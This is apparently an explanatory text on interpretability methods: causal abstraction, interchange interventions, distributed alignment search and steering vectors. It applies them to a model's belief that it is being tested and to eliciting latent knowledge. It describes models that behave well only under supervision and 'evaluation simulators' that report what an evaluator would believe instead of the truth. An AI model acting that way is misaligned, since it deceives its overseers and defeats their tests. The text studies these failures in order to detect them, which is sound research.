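The theorems about incentives concern policies, and activations are only steps in computing a policy. Two networks can compute the same policy by different steps, so a result about all optimal policies cannot establish that a particular network contains anything like a belief. To establish that, a researcher has to examine the network itself.

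### Matching a network to an algorithm

Suppose an algorithm adds three digits in two steps. It first computes S = a + b and then the total, S + c. Here are three small networks that also add three digits, each with two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂:

| Network | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | a + b | c | h₁ + h₂ |
| regrouped | a | b + c | h₁ + h₂ |
| mixed | a + b + 3c | a + b − c | (h₁ + h₂) / 2 |

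All three always give the right total, so we can't tell from their answers which of them, if any, uses S.

*Causal abstraction* makes the question precise. We need a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

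τ(the network's state after I) = the algorithm's state after ω(I).

In other words, we get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues' definition contains no probabilities because a network's activations are deterministic once its input is fixed.

Researchers test a proposed match with *interchange interventions*, a form of *activation patching*. They run the network on a source input and record part of its state, then run it on a base input and overwrite that part with the recorded values.

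Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input 4, 5, 8. In the source run, S is 9. If we set S to 9 in the base run, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

In the plain network, we match S with h₁. Setting h₁ to 9 in the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12, as it should. With the same match in the regrouped network, the source value of h₁ is 4, so the output is 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 12. This match gives the right answer only when the base and the source have the same b, which happens one time in ten if all digits are equally likely. Geiger and colleagues call the proportion of agreements the *interchange intervention accuracy*. It is 100 per cent for the plain network and 10 per cent for this match with the regrouped one.

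In the mixed network, neither neuron carries S alone. Copying h₁ from the source run gives an output of (33 + 0) / 2 = 16.5, which is not a whole number. But we can describe the two neurons in other coordinates, S = (h₁ + 3h₂) / 4 and c = (h₁ − h₂) / 4. In the base run, S and c are both 3. Setting S to 9 while keeping c at 3 means setting h₁ to 18 and h₂ to 6, and the output is 12. The network therefore contains S, spread over two neurons that each also carry c.

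Real networks seem to resemble the mixed one more closely. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) searches for suitable coordinates automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the change of coordinates until interchange interventions produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task about two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. They build a network by hand to follow this algorithm and check by computer that it does under every interchange intervention. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to combine one base input with two sources. When they instead train a network on the task, inspecting its weights doesn't show whether it follows the algorithm, but DAS finds a rotation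 of its activations that matches the algorithm.

### Nested counterfactuals that a computer can run

An interchange intervention is a nested counterfactual, like the one that defines an instrumental control incentive. Without a recording, the lecturer could not make her students stay at home as they would if there were one, but an engineer running a network on one input can quickly set some of its activations to the values they would have on another.

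An engineer can also deal with a recanting witness, because she can run a network on two inputs with the same noise and record every activation both times. *Path patching* then passes an activation's value from one run to some later parts of the network and its value from the other run to the rest. No experiment could show what mood the same user would have been in after each of two posts.

So the functions that were unknown for schools and clinics are all available for a network's activations. We still don't know which activations, if any, should be identified with the variable.

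### A dormant pathway

Even a patch that has exactly the predicted effect can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that DAS can combine activations that have no effect on behaviour with a *dormant* part of the network, which never varies between inputs but would affect behaviour if it did. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

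A network with three hidden neurons illustrates this. Let x be 1 if the prompt describes a test and 0 otherwise. The neurons are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so x affects the output only through h₃.

Suppose a researcher proposes that the sum m = h₁ + h₂ represents "this is a test". She patches m and holds the difference h₁ − h₂ fixed.

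| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 0, with m from the other run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1, with m from the other run | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Both patches reverse the output completely because they move h₂ away from zero for the first time, and the output depends on h₂. The result looks the same as if m were the network's only record of x. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would have no effect, because h₁ doesn't affect the output and h₂ has the same value in both runs.

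It would be wrong to say that the network behaves differently in tests *because of* m, since m plays no part in how the network normally gets from the prompt to the output. Patching m does control the output, though, which is enough for someone who only wants a way to control it.

### Activations outside their normal range

In the table, checking h₂ would have revealed the problem, because no input can make it 0.5. Grant and colleagues find that interventions often produce states that no input can.

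Suppose that a network's states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1, and that we patch one state by replacing its second coordinate with that of another. If the two states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), measured from the centre, the patched state is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patches of this kind will produce a state outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

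In the mixed network, the choice of coordinates affects whether an intervention produces a state that some input could have produced. Exchanging S always does, because every S from 0 to 18 can occur with every c from 0 to 9. Copying h₁ alone gave S = 8.25 and c = 8.25, which no digits can produce.

They then compare natural and patched activations for three common methods: shifting activations by an average difference, rebuilding them with a *sparse autoencoder* (a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once), and DAS. In all three, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than samples of natural activations were from each other, even though such methods can predict behaviour accurately. They also cite experiments that scaled a feature to as much as 15 times its value.

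As Grant and colleagues say, this does not make the methods invalid. A change is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v has no effect. A patch that makes a positive number larger is also harmless if later layers use only the number's sign. A change is dangerous if it activates a normally inactive pathway, or alters behaviour in circumstances that the researcher did not test.

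Adding v leaves the product unchanged but can change the individual terms that add up to it. The same patch can therefore be harmless for a claim about the product and still mislead a researcher who wants to explain those terms.

Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a penalty during DAS training for patched activations that stray from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the patched activations closer to natural ones with no loss of accuracy in predicting behaviour. They call the method an initial step. The penalty also does not establish what a variable means, since a natural state can still be mislabelled.

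### A map that does the network's work

The regrouped network adds b and c first, so it seems not to contain S = a + b. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, h₃ = b, that has no effect on the output. We can then define S = h₁ + h₃ and a second coordinate, h₂ − h₃, which equals c.

On the base input 1, 2, 3, the neurons are 1, 5 and 2. To set S to 9 while keeping h₃ and the second coordinate fixed, we set h₁ to 7. The output is 7 + 5 = 12, which matches the algorithm, as it will for every other base and source. The interchange intervention accuracy has risen from 10 to 100 per cent, even though the change of coordinates, not the network, adds a to b.

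Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If researchers may use any invertible map between activations and variables, however complicated, they can match practically any network with any algorithm for the same task. The proof needs assumptions that Sutter and colleagues consider fairly weak, mainly that different inputs lead to different activations and that the later layers can produce every output. Roughly, a powerful enough map can then recover the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that lead to the algorithm's output.

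They tested this on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. One task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to" with the right name. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on this task with language models, and over 80 per cent on the task with pairs of shapes. Earlier DAS experiments had found that the first layer was easier to match with the algorithm than later ones, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps.

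The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. The general result then no longer applies, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes do not. Geiger and colleagues prefer to leave this assumption out of the theory and treat the choice of features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. Interchange intervention accuracy alone cannot test that hypothesis, because Sutter and colleagues' result implies that a sufficiently complicated map would always pass. Linearity also does not guarantee that only one algorithm fits, since the example with the spare neuron used a linear map.

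A researcher can at least test how well the same kind of map does on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed. This suggests that a trained network contributes something a random one does not, and that the map's complexity is worth reporting along with its accuracy. But they see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

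### Steering the belief that "this is a test"

Developers have a practical reason to want to intervene on a model's belief that it is being tested. If the model behaves well only when it holds that belief, tests will make its behaviour look better than it is. One learner in Langlois and Everitt's simulation had this kind of policy, completing its task properly only under supervision.

The obvious experiment is *activation steering*. The developer collects pairs of prompts that differ in whether they describe a test, and averages the differences between the resulting activations to get a *steering vector* v. While the model runs, she replaces the activations h in some layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength and direction of the change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends steering as a causality test for *probes*, which are small classifiers that predict a concept from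 activations. A probe may accurately detect a test from activations that have no influence on the model's behaviour. If changing the activations consistently changes the behaviour, this is evidence that they do influence it.

Suppose a company tries this on its expense model, using claims that lack receipts and clearly look like tests. These are invented results:

| What the company does to the activations | Claims wrongly approved |
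|---|---|
| nothing | 2% |
| subtracts the test vector | 10% |
| adds a random vector of the same length | 2% |
| adds a vector from the same prompts with random signs | 3% |

It is tempting to conclude that the belief in a test was preventing 8 per cent of claims from being wrongly approved.

The last two rows are controls. The random vector shows that not every disturbance makes the model lax. For the last row, the company reverses the sign of randomly chosen differences before averaging them, so that whatever they have in common mostly cancels. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of the controls needed to credit a change in behaviour to a labelled direction, points out that earlier work had not measured how much of the target such a vector retains. With 100 pairs, the average of the random signs typically has a magnitude of about 0.1, so a tenth of the test vector may remain. The 3 per cent in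 the last row could therefore be a weak version of the effect rather than the result of a harmless disturbance.

Neither control shows that *only* the belief changed. Suppose that the prompts describing tests also contained more dubious claims than the others. The vector then combines "this is a test" with "this looks like fraud", and subtracting it reduces both. Suppose the true rates of wrong approval are:

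| | Suspects fraud | Does not suspect fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the claim for a test | 2% | 9% |
| Takes the claim for real | 3% | 10% |

The company moved the model from the top left to the bottom right. Changing the belief about the test alone would have raised wrong approvals by only one percentage point. Trying a random vector would not expose the mistake, because a random vector has little to do with either belief. One label covers a mixture, as with the two kinds of cholesterol, so the result depends on which parts the intervention changes.

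The company could make better pairs by writing each claim twice, once as a test and once as real, so that fraud should look equally likely in both versions. It could also build a separate vector for suspicion and check whether the test vector still has an effect when suspicion is held fixed. Asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test is less conclusive, because the test vector might make the word "test" less likely without changing whatever influences the approvals.

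Heckerman and Shachter's definition suggests a further check. An atomic intervention that sets the belief to "real" should change nothing when the belief is already "real". If the vector also raises approvals for claims the model already represents as real, it is affecting behaviour by a route other than the belief.

However, ordinary steering cannot pass this check fairly because it adds a fixed amount instead of setting a value, which makes it a soft intervention in the terms of the first section. Suppose the activations measure +1 along the test direction for obvious tests and −1 for real claims. Subtracting 2 makes an obvious test look like a real claim, but it also moves a real claim to −3, a value that natural inputs may never have produced. For this check, the company should set the measurement to −1 instead.

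There may also be no single direction to set. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that a fixed vector works well when the differences between pairs point in the same direction, and poorly when they don't. Suppose that invented company names add (2, 0) to two of the activations and exam-style questions add (0, 2). The average vector is (1, 1). Subtracting it from the activations for a prompt with an invented company name leaves (1, −1), so half of the name's effect remains and the second activation is below its normal value. Evidence that *SteerCheck* gathers from other studies supports this, since the effects of steering vectors vary between models and can change when the prompts do.

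Even a perfect intervention on this belief would be a post-policy intervention, since the weights stay fixed. It would show how this one trained model responds when it believes a test is a real claim. A response incentive is a stronger condition because it concerns every optimal policy, and training the same model again might produce a different response.

Geiger and colleagues similarly distinguish control from explanation. A successful interchange intervention implies that one can control the network, but successful steering does not imply that one knows how the network reasons. Steering can change an activation that has the same value for every possible input, like h₂ in the network with the dormant pathway. An interchange intervention on that activation would never have an effect, because the source and base inputs always give it the same value.

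### Rewarding answers when nobody can check them

If developers cannot reliably locate a model's belief, they might train the model to report it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study whether such training can work.

The first example is a system that answers questions about the weather. It receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, which the sunshine has affected. The developers see the same reports but not the sunshine, so sunshine is *latent* for them. The system's answer is the decision D, and the reward in training is the utility U. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to U because developers cannot base a reward on something they do not observe.

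Friedl and colleagues use two models of the environment, the true one and the agent's own. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's true value, and *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable in the agent's model after its observations. A football referee may honestly make a wrong offside call by relying on assistants who are right 99 per cent of the time. Another referee, who wrongly thinks that his assistants took bribes, is also honest when he overrules their correct report, but his mistake comes from his own model.

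The definitions assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the true one and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Friedl and colleagues also consider only questions about the value of a variable. They prove that, under further conditions, a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. One might therefore hope to produce honesty by rewarding true answers.

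The obstacle is that the evaluator who decides which answers count as true may be mistaken. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and the developers reward an agent for giving the same label. The agent might say what it believes, or it might be an *evaluation simulator*, which says what the engineer would believe.

| Code | Engineer's label | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
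| correct | correct | correct | correct |
| obvious fault | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| subtle fault | correct | faulty | correct |

The simulator gets more reward if the training code contains subtle faults that the engineer predictably misses. Friedl and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if the evaluator makes such *learnable mistakes* in training, every agent that is optimal under all the training conditions is dishonest. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the engineer accidentally mislabels one piece of code in ten, the truth is still the best guess about her label.

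Their impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. In the table, this means training only on the first two rows. Both agents then earn the maximum reward, so the reward does not distinguish between them. According to the theorem, a training strategy that is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well in training may produce the simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes under some other conditions.

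The proof compares two utility functions, one that rewards saying what is true and one that rewards agreeing with the evaluator. They have the same optimal policies in training but different ones elsewhere. A perfectly capable agent that pursues agreement with the evaluator therefore passes every stage of training, then gives the wrong answer about the subtle fault.

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the training process is indifferent. If a process might return any agent with a perfect record, it might return a bad one, and this follows almost directly from the definitions. Real training processes are more likely to reach some solutions than others, for example because some are easier to learn. The theorem would not apply to a process that favoured honest agents over equally successful simulators. Friedl and colleagues show that an indifferent process cannot guarantee an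 honest agent, but they give no probability that a given process will produce a simulator.

### Reading the answer from the network

The impossibility theorem concerns training that depends only on an agent's behaviour. If developers could read the agent's belief about the code from its activations, they could reward the agent for reporting that belief, and the theorem would not apply. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods for this, but leave it to future work.

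However, they assume that "this code is faulty" is a variable in the agent's model and that everybody's questions refer to it. Causal abstraction is supposed to test whether variables are shared in this way. In a real network, someone has to find a map from activations to that variable, and the network may categorize the possible faults quite differently. They acknowledge that it is then hard even to say what an honest answer would be.

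Training a probe raises the evaluator's problem again. On simple code, "faulty" and "the engineer would call it faulty" always have the same value, so a probe trained on the engineer's labels could find either. Interchange interventions on simple code might show that the network has two separate sets of activations and that only one affects its answers, but they would not show which set represents whether the code is faulty, because the labels fit both.

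A powerful probe could make matters worse, because the activations may contain enough information to reconstruct the code. The probe could then learn to find faults that the network itself had not detected, and its output would be correct without reflecting what the model believes. This is the same mistake as crediting the regrouped network with an addition that the map performed.

Developers can separate the two candidates by planting subtle faults. They then know the truth in cases where the engineer is wrong, and can see which activations vary with the truth and which vary with her label. They can also patch those activations and check whether the model's answer changes. The results are good evidence about faults like the planted ones. For faults the developers could not have recognised or invented, they have to assume that the same activations still represent the same thing.
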